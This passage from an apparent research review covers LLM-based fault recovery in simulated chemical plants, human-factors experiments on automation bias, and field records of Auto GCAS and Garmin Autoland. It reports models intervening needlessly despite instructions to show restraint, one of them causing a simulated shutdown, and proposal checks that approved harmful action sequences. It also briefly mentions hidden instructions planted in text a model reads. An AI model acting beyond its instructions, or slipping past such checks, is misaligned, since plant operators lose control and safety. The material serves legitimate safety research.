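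All of GPT-4o-mini's failures on the mixing plant came from unnecessary actions, and it never left out a pump or valve that the recovery needed. With the weakened pump, it chose the right route but also switched on the main pump, which should have stayed off. It switched something on 184 times in those runs, and 71 of those actions were wrong. With the faulty sensor, it often chose the bypass when the main route still worked, and then carried out that plan without error.

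On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The models differed most when the cooling valve was stuck. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average but always found acceptable setpoints, while GPT-4o-mini failed every time the check rejected its first proposal. Feedback can correct a small mistake, but it did not help GPT-4o-mini, which had misunderstood the problem. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as failed whenever the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept running, so these failures were not simulated accidents.

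The planner had an easier task than an operator would, because it received the fault's location from the monitoring software. The samples are also small. If runs are independent, a planner that succeeds 75% of the time would score ten out of ten about once in 18 sets of ten runs. Both models were chosen for speed and low cost, and both were old by late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

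### Finding a route and holding a temperature

An earlier study, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), tested route-finding on its own, using randomly generated state machines, which are maps of operating states and the permitted moves between them. The abstract reports 180 of these maps, but the results tables imply 200. Language models had to find a path from a faulty state to normal operation, with up to five retries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time, on maps with up to 25 states. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps and often proposed a path that the software had just told it to avoid.

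Textbook search algorithms solve this problem exactly and almost instantly. The result shows that a language model can follow a map of the plant, but it is not a reason to use a language model when the map is complete. There is a stronger case for using language models on faults that nobody has fully described in advance, but tests on random maps do not cover those faults.

In the same study, models controlled two small laboratory heaters, with a fan cooling one of them to imitate a fault. On the hardware, GPT-3.5 missed the target temperature by an average of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary feedback controller. The gap was wider in simulation, where the average errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees. The models also made basic errors in physics, such as ignoring heat loss. In one comparison, a model's forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds. Such errors are a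 good reason to use a simulator for the predictions instead.

### Newer models against conventional control

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested newer models on a harder plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. In this standard test problem, recycled material links a reactor to several other vessels, so a disturbance in one place can cause trouble elsewhere hours later. The models were Claude Sonnet-5 (at high and low reasoning effort), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could change setpoints, switch on control functions that engineers had prepared, run approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing.

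Each configuration had 39 simulated two-day runs. In 15, the plant would settle without help. In another 15, basic control would end in an emergency shutdown. In the remaining nine, the plant had to change product grade. Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort and DeepSeek-V4-Flash prevented every shutdown. Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort had one shutdown, and GLM-5.2 had two.

Full conventional control also prevented every shutdown, as did a script with nine fixed rules that received the same information as the models. Full conventional control produced more, averaging 1,123 cubic metres per run against 987 to 1,058 for the language models. The "basic" control that failed had some of its conventional functions switched off, and the models recovered the plant largely by switching them back on. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can find the right prepared response than that it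 can invent a new one.

The models were much better than the script at naming the cause. Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort ended with a correct diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 for the script. Its first diagnosis was right in only 10 runs, and it reached a correct diagnosis and kept to it in 22. A successful recovery is weak evidence that the software diagnosed the fault correctly. In a side experiment, a conventional classifier identified only about half the faults, yet acting on its answers prevented a shutdown in all 16 test cases, because one general-purpose response worked for most of them.

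Needless intervention was the most common weakness. The language models acted in 40 of the 60 runs where the plant would have settled by itself. The script acted in 4 of 15 such runs, and conventional control in none. The models had been told to show restraint and had an exact forecast of the next six hours without intervention.

Most of these interventions did little harm, but one caused a shutdown. The feed composition was varying at random, which basic control could handle, and the reactor pressure was close to normal. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a combination of faults and made five changes in under six hours, including a 25% cut in production. Together the changes set off a slow oscillation in the liquid levels, which drained a vessel downstream and shut the plant down 16.5 hours into the run.

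The simulated check did not prevent this because it tested each change separately and looked only six hours ahead, so it approved five changes that were acceptable individually but not in sequence. The other two shutdowns also followed from wrong diagnoses and a series of approved changes, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the check rejected any proposals in one of those runs. With the checks removed, Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort still prevented a shutdown in all 39 runs.

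Alhazmi proposes a gate that blocks any action while the forecast without intervention stays within limits. This would directly address the needless actions, but in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cautious version of the gate reduced the share of time the system ran without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%.

The model's performance also depends on how the software presents plant data. When the plant summary listed the desired and measured product grades separately, Claude Sonnet-5 did nothing in three runs where the product was far off target. Once the summary included the difference between the two, the model responded correctly in every run. The average error across the grade-change runs fell from 4.8 to 0.3 percentage points, with no change to the model.

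*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) also found that language models do better at some supervisory tasks than others. In this study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adjusted the targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. In its best range of conditions, it reached new targets with just over a third of the accumulated error of a conventional predictive controller. When it had to hold the column steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times the conventional controller's. This suggests leaving routine disturbances to conventional control, although the study did not test fault recovery.

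Rosenthal's safety check had a different weakness from Alhazmi's. It could block even a well-behaved proposal when the column's target lay exactly on a safety limit. In one large set of runs, 534 of the check's 590 interventions occurred with the target on a limit. Engineers therefore have to set the targets and the check together.

### Whether checking proposals helps

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared several kinds of check on one simulated plant, in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. They used 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without a language model, 18 of the scenarios ended in a plant stop. In this study the software also had to identify the faults, and a rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios.

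All proposals had to be valid commands. One arrangement had no further check, and another had the language model judge its own proposal in a second call. The others checked proposals with a simulation, with written rules about evidence and authority like those of Misra and colleagues, or with both. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

| Language model | No check | Model as judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
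|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding every 5 minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, deciding at new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, deciding at new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, deciding at new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every arrangement did better than using no language model. Checks helped most when the model could keep intervening or was very small, and otherwise made little difference. Each cell comes from one run of each scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. The two GPT-5 nano rows also differ in how the software diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so the schedule may not be the only reason their results differ.

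Using the model as its own judge is the least convincing safeguard. It increased the number of stops in two of the five rows, and both calls may make the same mistake because they use the same model. The rules greatly improved Llama 3.2 3B's results. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model did nothing, while the version with rules started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Having to fill in a structured record of evidence and procedure may have led the model to the right command, so the improvement may not have come from blocking bad actions.

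In one scenario, similar to the leaking tank in the previous section, a drum that collects liquid from the column began to leak at minute 10. Without a language model, the plant stopped at about minute 46. When GPT-5 nano acted without a check, it lowered the drum's target level, so the controllers drew off more liquid and the plant stopped at about minute 23. With the simulated check, the software instead reduced production and the demand on the drum, which kept enough liquid in it until the leak ended. In additional trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes still proposed drawing more liquid from a draining drum, even though their prompts included its level.

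For the four scenarios in which the column lost most of its cooling, a separate search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. If not, the right response was to alert an operator or shut down in an orderly way. A count of plant stops does not show whether the AI system recognised this in time.

### Reinforcement learning

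A controller based on reinforcement learning is trained in recovery before it enters service, so it can respond without waiting for a language model to write an answer. This training requires a large amount of data, and Vyas, Gill and colleagues list two further obstacles in chemical plants: a controller trained for one system may not work on another, and engineers must design the reward carefully. A planner based on a language model avoids this training but needs a detailed description of the plant.

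Vyas, Gill and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in building climate control, where a language model performed about as well as reinforcement learning. None of the recovery experiments described here included a reinforcement-learning controller, so they cannot show which approach handles faults better.

### Conditions for use in a real plant

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues say that before a plant uses such a planner, it should ensure that the language model never has the authority to execute its own proposals. They also say the software must log each proposal, the plant information behind it, the result of the check and the outcome. They call this log "non-negotiable for industrial use". Investigators could use it to reconstruct a bad decision, but the log alone does not show an operator what is happening at the time.

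Operators should also keep the model at a fixed version and record that version with every decision. Before an update, they should replay a library of recorded faults and accept the new version only if its proposals still pass the checks. This guards against unannounced changes by the supplier, but only for faults in the library. The plant needs a clear boundary between its control network and its office systems, because someone could hide instructions to the model in the text it reads.

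Preparing the plant description is likely to take the most work. Engineers have to collect and reconcile diagrams, operating limits and lists of interlocks, and keep people involved in reviewing anything critical to safety.

### What simulation leaves out

The tests make diagnosis easier than it would be in service. Vyas, Gill and colleagues supplied the fault's location, Alhazmi's models chose from a list of 12 causes, and the diagnostic programs in OperAItor chose from a catalogue of known faults. A flexible planner might be most useful when a fault is missing from the list, but its simulated check then has no suitable model to run.

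The simulators were also unrealistically accurate. In Alhazmi's tests, the language model and the check used the same simulator, which was given the exact state of the plant and the disturbance affecting it. OperAItor's simulated check ran on a perfect copy of the plant. If a simulator at a real plant underestimated how quickly deposits were building up, the planner could choose too small a correction and the check could approve it. OperAItor's safety interlocks, its last line of protection, also read the plant's true state, so a faulty sensor could affect the controllers but not the interlocks.

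Language models can also take too long to decide. OperAItor paused the simulated plant while the language model was working. With Mistral 7B and a simulated check, a decision took 405 seconds on average. The plant stops about 414 seconds after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, so a decision that slow would leave almost no time to start the spare. In the 2025 heater study, the real heaters kept changing temperature while the model prepared its answer, so the model had outdated information and needed more retries. Decisions took an average of 34 seconds on the real hardware and 12 seconds in simulation.

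None of the experiments measured how operators react. Misra and colleagues state that they have not established whether such advice suits the people who must use it. In Alhazmi's tests, a needless change that did not shut the plant down still counted as continued operation, but in a control room someone would have to work out why production had fallen. Even a correct recovery can mask the fault. Lowering the inlet flow to a fouled reactor can hold its temperature steady while the deposit keeps growing, and a simulation would record this as a success even if no one arranged to clean the reactor.

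## Experiments with people who supervise automated fault management

Psychologists have studied for more than twenty years how automated fault diagnosis and repair affects operators. In their experiments, automated help usually makes people faster and more accurate when it works correctly. Many people also accept a wrong diagnosis, including some who have just looked at readings that contradict it. Researchers still disagree about whether more automation makes its failures worse. Most of the experiments used conventional software or an aid with scripted answers, so they are better evidence of how people respond to automated help than of how AI performs.

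### A simulated spacecraft cabin

*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) tested people operating a simulated system that controls the atmosphere in a spacecraft. They were helped by an expert system, an older form of AI that reasons from knowledge people have written down. At the low level of automation, it provided a fault-finding guide. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery, which the operator then carried out. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery unless the operator stopped it. In 10% of the trials, the expert system failed completely and operators had to manage without it.

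While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults more accurately and quickly and felt less burdened. When it failed, the time they took to identify a fault increased more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, which the researchers had not expected. Records of which readings people looked at suggest that this was because operators at the high level, unlike those at the medium level, did not have to carry out the recovery and used the time to examine the fault. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that more automation need not leave operators less aware of what is happening, as long as the interface makes information easy to look up.

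Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, point to a compulsory pause as another possible reason for the high-level aid's advantage. The aid always waited for a fixed time before acting, so that the operator could veto the recovery. Operators could not shorten this wait by confirming quickly, whereas at the other levels they could hurry. Participants also improved a great deal with practice, which makes the levels harder to compare.

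### The same task without the pause

Manzey and colleagues used a revised version of the simulation in which the most automated aid acted as soon as the operator confirmed its diagnosis. The simulated system regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space capsule. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, an alarm lights up, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator or an automated aid has to control the affected part of the system. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, so the researchers could record which readings each person checked.

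The participants were 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. Each of the other three had a different aid. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third also carried out those actions after the student confirmed. Everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with at least six faults in each. The aids were available only in the three middle blocks, where they gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

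| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

In the first block, when the groups worked by hand, they ordered the right repair at the first attempt for 81% to 87% of faults. The groups then given an aid rose to about 100%, while the group without one averaged 91%. The most automated aid brought the largest gains. Its better oxygen control is unsurprising, since it was the only aid that controlled oxygen for the student. Students also accepted its diagnoses more than 7 seconds sooner, even though all three aids gave the same diagnoses.

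In the last block, the students had to work without the aid, which tested what researchers call return-to-manual performance. Those who had used an aid now identified faults faster than in the first block, whichever aid it was. Students whose aid had only diagnosed or advised had also become much better at controlling the oxygen by hand, because they had continued to do it themselves. Students whose aid had controlled the oxygen for them were slightly worse at it than at the start.

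This effect was weak, but the students had used the aid for only two hours. Manzey and colleagues note that in real workplaces such effects develop over months or years, so the experiment may understate them.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the three aids were small enough to be due to chance, so leaving the actions to the students did not protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

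Of the 18 students who missed the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had stopped checking. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had before, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people keep checking from habit but no longer take in what they see.

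They tested this explanation in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student responded to the final diagnosis, which was wrong, and the researchers asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

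In any plant that relies on a person to approve what the software proposes, a log would record that the operator had opened the right displays before approving, but not whether the operator had understood them.

Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. For the most complex faults, the readings fitted two diagnoses, and students had to intervene in the system to find out which was right. Those with the most automated aid often looked at the readings but did not intervene. They no longer had to operate the controls during a repair, and they seem to have stopped using them for diagnosis too.

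### What experience of failure changes

In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the beginning of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, only 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, trust fell sharply after the early failure, then slowly recovered as the aid proved right again. They kept checking thoroughly throughout, looking at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students without that experience. This suggests that operators can come to trust an aid again without becoming careless, at least within one session.

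However, experience with one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports an experiment with 24 participants, some of whom experienced missed alarms during training while the others were only told that failures could happen. The first group later monitored the plant more carefully for faults that the alarm might miss. But they were no more careful about checking the aid's diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one, so training with missed alarms does not replace training with wrong diagnoses.

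The same Berlin group tested the effect of tiredness by having 32 students do the task once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. Of the 16 who received the wrong diagnosis by day, 7 followed it, compared with only 1 of the 16 who received it at night. The tired students checked more thoroughly, apparently to compensate for their tiredness, but responded more slowly to a secondary task. When the aid stopped at night, those who had relied on it for repairs had the most trouble working by hand. Tired operators may therefore check a diagnosis more carefully but still do worse when they have to take over from the machine.

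These results apply only partly to AI aids. In the first experiment, the students' aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. In Alhazmi's simulations, Claude Sonnet-5's first diagnosis was usually wrong, even at high reasoning effort. Operators would soon learn to doubt such a system, so they might follow fewer of its errors but spend more time checking it. A more accurate model would resemble the aid in these experiments more closely, because its errors would be rare enough for operators to stop expecting them.

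### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve results while the automation works and to lead to worse results when it fails. The degree of automation is how much of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out the machine does. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021), a lecture for NASA, compares this trade-off to felling trees, and the idea is known as the lumberjack effect. The usual explanation is that operators with less to do pay less attention and so lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

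In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The experiments measured different things on different scales, so the researchers ranked the systems within each one. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, this is

τ = (A − D)/N,

where N is the number of pairs of systems, A is the number of pairs in which the more automated system had the better result, and D is the number in which it had the worse one. With three systems there are three pairs. If more automation did better in all three, τ is +1. If it did better in two and worse in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33.

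Across 16 experiments, the average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was +0.51. In nine experiments that measured performance after the automation failed, the average correlation was −0.34. Situation awareness also declined with more automation, with an average correlation of −0.29 across 11 experiments. The direction of these results fits the lumberjack effect. The size of the harm remains unknown because the correlations use rankings, which treat a small but statistically significant difference like a large one. In an experiment with only two systems, any significant difference gives a correlation of +1 or −1.

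The researchers also looked for the degree of automation at which harm begins. In six experiments where automation rose from analysing information to choosing actions, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, much stronger than the overall average. They concluded that people should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both done by the Berlin group with the simulated capsule. In one, students who received a list of actions did as well after a breakdown as those who received only a diagnosis, and performance was worse only when the aid also carried out the actions. The other compared diagnosis alone with full execution. The evidence therefore supports keeping people in practice at carrying out recoveries more strongly than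 it supports making them choose the actions.

### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that such results should not guide the design of complex plants. Only four experiments used people other than students, and in two of those, the task did not match the participants' own work. In one of these two, military personnel did worse at a routine task when they had more automation. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how people coped when the aid broke down, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

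Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that automation can be divided into neat levels. Several airlines defined fixed levels for their pilots and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that do not fit a single scale. The two researchers came to their doubts gradually, and the subtitle of their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), refers to four studies "on the road to disillusionment".

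Jamieson and Skraaning's most direct test of the lumberjack effect took place in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not measurably worsen the crews' performance in the failure scenarios or change their workload. It increased their situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

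Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected the same year, in their reply *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the automation had never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the software that guided the crew through the procedures kept working. Software that helps with faults may well be more useful the more it does, as long as it is right. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the software itself to stop or recommend a wrong step.

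They also criticised the measurements. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit of automation in normal operation with the harm in a failure. It had only eight crews per condition, which may be too few to reveal a real difference. The awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When asked directly, the operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

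Jamieson and Skraaning maintain their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and again warn designers that evidence for the effect in complex workplaces is lacking. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few studies with real operators in realistic settings, and they call the question open.

The two sides have largely tested different situations. The laboratory experiments show that people who have not practised a task do it less well when the machine stops doing it for them. The nuclear study shows that trained crews can use highly automated procedures and still deal with a stuck valve, with any harm too small for the study to detect. This is good evidence that automation does not always make crews less capable. But the nuclear study did not test what happens when the aid itself fails, as when an AI system misdiagnoses a fault.

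In an older experiment described by Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder gave professional pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. One version identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both versions improved decisions when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, often following the advice although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the version that recommended actions. This result supports the lumberjack effect among experts, though Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 critique mentions only the benefit of the aid in routine use in its list of professional studies.

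The Berlin experiments found no such difference between aids when the diagnosis was wrong. Taken together, the experiments suggest that wrong advice is dangerous at every degree of automation and may be more dangerous when it includes an action. Leaving the last step to a person is not enough to remove that risk.

### What counts as a failure of automation

The objection that the aid had not failed led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what counts as an automation failure. They proposed a classification that covers systemic failures as well as programs that crash or lose power. In a systemic failure, a program may work as written but act on data from a faulty sensor, as in the Boeing 737 crash near Amsterdam. The classification also includes breakdowns in interaction, such as when a machine has modes its operators do not know about, and human or organisational problems such as poor training.

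Fifteen commentaries on the proposal followed. One of them, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024), accepts that complex systems fail in more ways than the narrow definition covers but doubts that researchers need to agree on a classification. People usually speak of failure when a system falls well short of what they expect. They may disagree about whether the system includes its operators and their employer, and about who sets the expectations. Hospital monitors, for example, can each work correctly but together produce so many alarms that staff stop responding.

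Chiou's main concern is blame. After an accident, the term "automation failure" leads investigators to examine the technology, and "human performance" leads them to examine the operator. Neither term draws attention to a company that did not test the equipment under realistic conditions, or to a regulator that allowed this. The categories also overlap. If operators do not understand their equipment, the training may have been too short, or the interface may have been too confusing for any reasonable training to be enough. Chiou therefore suggests applying several labels to one case and using the classification mainly as a checklist for tests, so that the people responsible for each part have to solve the problem together.

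The broader definition is more useful for automated recovery. Many experiments simulate failure by switching off the aid, which makes the failure obvious. A recovery planner can do more damage while it appears to work, either by misdiagnosing the plant's condition or by masking a fault, as when it holds a temperature steady while deposits build up. The Berlin experiments with a wrong diagnosis come closer to the case of misdiagnosis. None of the experiments described here tested whether operators notice a masked fault.

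### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Bainbridge and Norman both argued that operators need to see how hard the automation is working. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested a version of this idea with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed what the automation was doing at the level of individual components, including controllers, interlocks and automatic protection. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed its activity. The researchers did not find the same benefit in that experiment.

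The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and how it was displayed to the crew. The procedure software may have been harder to follow because it carried out a plan with many steps, or because its displays were separate from those of the equipment. The results do not show which explanation is right, or that such displays are useless. Wickens's NASA lecture cites an experiment with an imperfect air traffic control aid as evidence that transparency can help when automation recommends actions.

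Of the kinds of recovery described earlier, a controller that slowly opens a coolant valve to make up for debris is component-level automation, and the nuclear experiments support displaying how much it is compensating. A language model that chooses a new operating state and sends a series of commands is more like the procedure software. Designers may still have good reasons to display its plan, but they cannot assume from these experiments that doing so will help operators handle faults better.

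### Control-room experiments with AI recommendations

Conventional aids have already helped people with similar tasks. In an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The software reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and reports a more recent experiment with AI.

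In one experiment, 47 participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. The software estimated the probability of different faults using a diagram of causes and effects built from expert knowledge, and suggested control values using a program trained by reinforcement learning. The participants received a short procedure that changed with the state of the plant, but they carried out the actions themselves. The researchers measured response times and accuracy, tracked eye movements, recorded heart rate and other signs of stress with a smartwatch, and used questionnaires to assess workload and awareness.

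People with the AI recommendations performed better and reported less workload. The effect on situation awareness is less clear, because the paper's abstract describes an increase while its introduction raises the possibility of a reduction and of too much reliance on the system. Different measures may explain this, since people rate their own understanding of the situation in one questionnaire, while in another method they answer questions about it and their answers are timed. A clear recommendation could make operators feel better informed without helping them answer such questions better. Comparing people with and without the aid does not show whether a more automated AI system would make its own failures worse.

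Abbas and colleagues also used the records to predict which participants would fail to handle a plant upset. A statistical model that infers a person's hidden state from a series of actions and plant readings was right 95.8% of the time. They propose that software use such predictions to decide when to offer more help, or even to take control and ask the operator to approve an automated recovery. This could help an operator who faces too many alarms at once, but the person asked for approval would be someone who had just been predicted to be unlikely to cope. In the Berlin experiments, rested and trained students handling only one fault often approved a wrong diagnosis, so an overloaded operator's approval could be a weak check on the AI's plan.

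## Field records from aircraft and power grids

Some automated recovery systems act too quickly for a person to approve what they do. The US Air Force fits fighter aircraft with software that pulls them up when they are about to hit the ground, and power companies use equipment that can switch a line back on within a second of a short circuit. These conventional systems follow rules engineers fixed in advance, so their records show what automated recovery can do but not how well AI would do it. The records include lives saved and a case in Virginia in which two recovery systems worked as designed but together disturbed the grid.

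### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent a crash when a pilot flies a working aircraft towards the ground without correcting its course. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. The software compares the aircraft's position and course with a stored terrain map, and keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It takes control only when that path is about to come within a set distance of the ground. It then flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. This is the run-time assurance described in the theory section, with the pilot in place of the unverified controller.

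A simplified calculation shows why the software cannot just use a fixed minimum height. An aircraft at speed v that pulls up with acceleration a follows roughly a circle of radius v²/a. Levelling out from a dive at angle γ therefore uses up a height of

h = (v²/a)(1 − cos γ).

An aircraft pulling out of a dive at 200 metres per second, with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, follows an arc with a radius of 1,000 metres. It loses about 134 metres of height levelling out from a 30-degree dive and 500 metres from a 60-degree dive. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 100 metres in the shallower dive and 173 in the steeper one. Recovery must therefore start at least about 234 metres above the ground in the shallower dive and 673 in the steeper one. A fixed height limit high enough for the steeper dive would interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

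Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, lists as one of the design requirements that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Waiting until the last moment helps meet this requirement, because almost any pilot able to pull up would have done so by then. The software therefore does not have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious or merely distracted. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

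### The count of saves

The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each was written. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest figure, 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Air Force Safety Center later disclosed that one of the F-22 pilots had become disoriented and lost control over Alaska in June 2020.

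In some of these cases, it is fairly clear that the aircraft would have crashed without the software. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart, each flying alone, so nobody else on board could have pulled up. A claimed save is less certain when the pilot was conscious, because the pilot might have reacted in the remaining second or two.

The Air Force Research Laboratory also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these, which would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths. However, the 98% is the system's expected performance, and a list of saves cannot confirm it without a count of the aircraft that had the system and still crashed into the ground.

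A count of saves also leaves out needless activations, in which the software pulls up an aircraft that was in no danger. The pilot quoted by Hobbs and colleagues warned that a single one could lead pilots to switch the system off. The system is still used on F-16s and was added to the F-35 in 2019. This suggests that needless activations have not been frequent enough to make the Air Force give it up, but it does not show how often they occur.

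### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Autoland is meant for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot or passenger can start it with a single button. It can also start by itself. For example, according to The Air Current, if cabin pressure is abnormally low, another Garmin function called Emergency Descent Mode brings the aircraft to a lower altitude, and Autoland takes over if that mode stays on long enough.

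Autoland appears to have worked this way in its first real emergency, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it developed a pressurisation problem. According to the operator's chief executive, as reported by FLYING, Autoland activated on its own after the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. (Cabin altitude is the height at which outside air has the same pressure as the cabin air.) The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

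Neither pilot was incapacitated, as AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) points out. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in service, including one built in 1984 that, according to King Air Magazine, had received the equipment only ten months earlier. But because the pilots could have taken over and landed the aircraft themselves, it is much weaker evidence that Autoland saved anyone's life.

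In this case, Autoland also made a wrong inference that did no harm. It treats a long emergency descent as a sign that nobody on board can fly, but two people could. Landing soon is still a sensible response to a loss of cabin pressure, whether or not the pilots are well. The loss from acting on the wrong diagnosis was therefore small, so the software did not need to be nearly certain (see the theory section).

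### Why these two systems work

Each system has one narrow task, and engineers could define in advance when it should start. Auto GCAS needs data on the aircraft's position, the ground and how the aircraft flies, but not on why the pilot has failed to act. Its response is always much the same, so test pilots could try it many times before it entered service. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a meeting between the Air Force squadron that tested Auto GCAS and a trainee whom the system saved after he lost consciousness.

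Lockheed Martin describes the accidents that Auto GCAS prevents as crashes of undamaged aircraft. The pilot has stopped flying, but the wings, engine and controls still work, so the software's model of what the aircraft can do remains accurate. A reactor with a blocked coolant valve, by contrast, has lost some of the capacity that its recovery depends on, and the software's model may not reflect how much. The aircraft record therefore provides little evidence about recovery from damage to the equipment itself.

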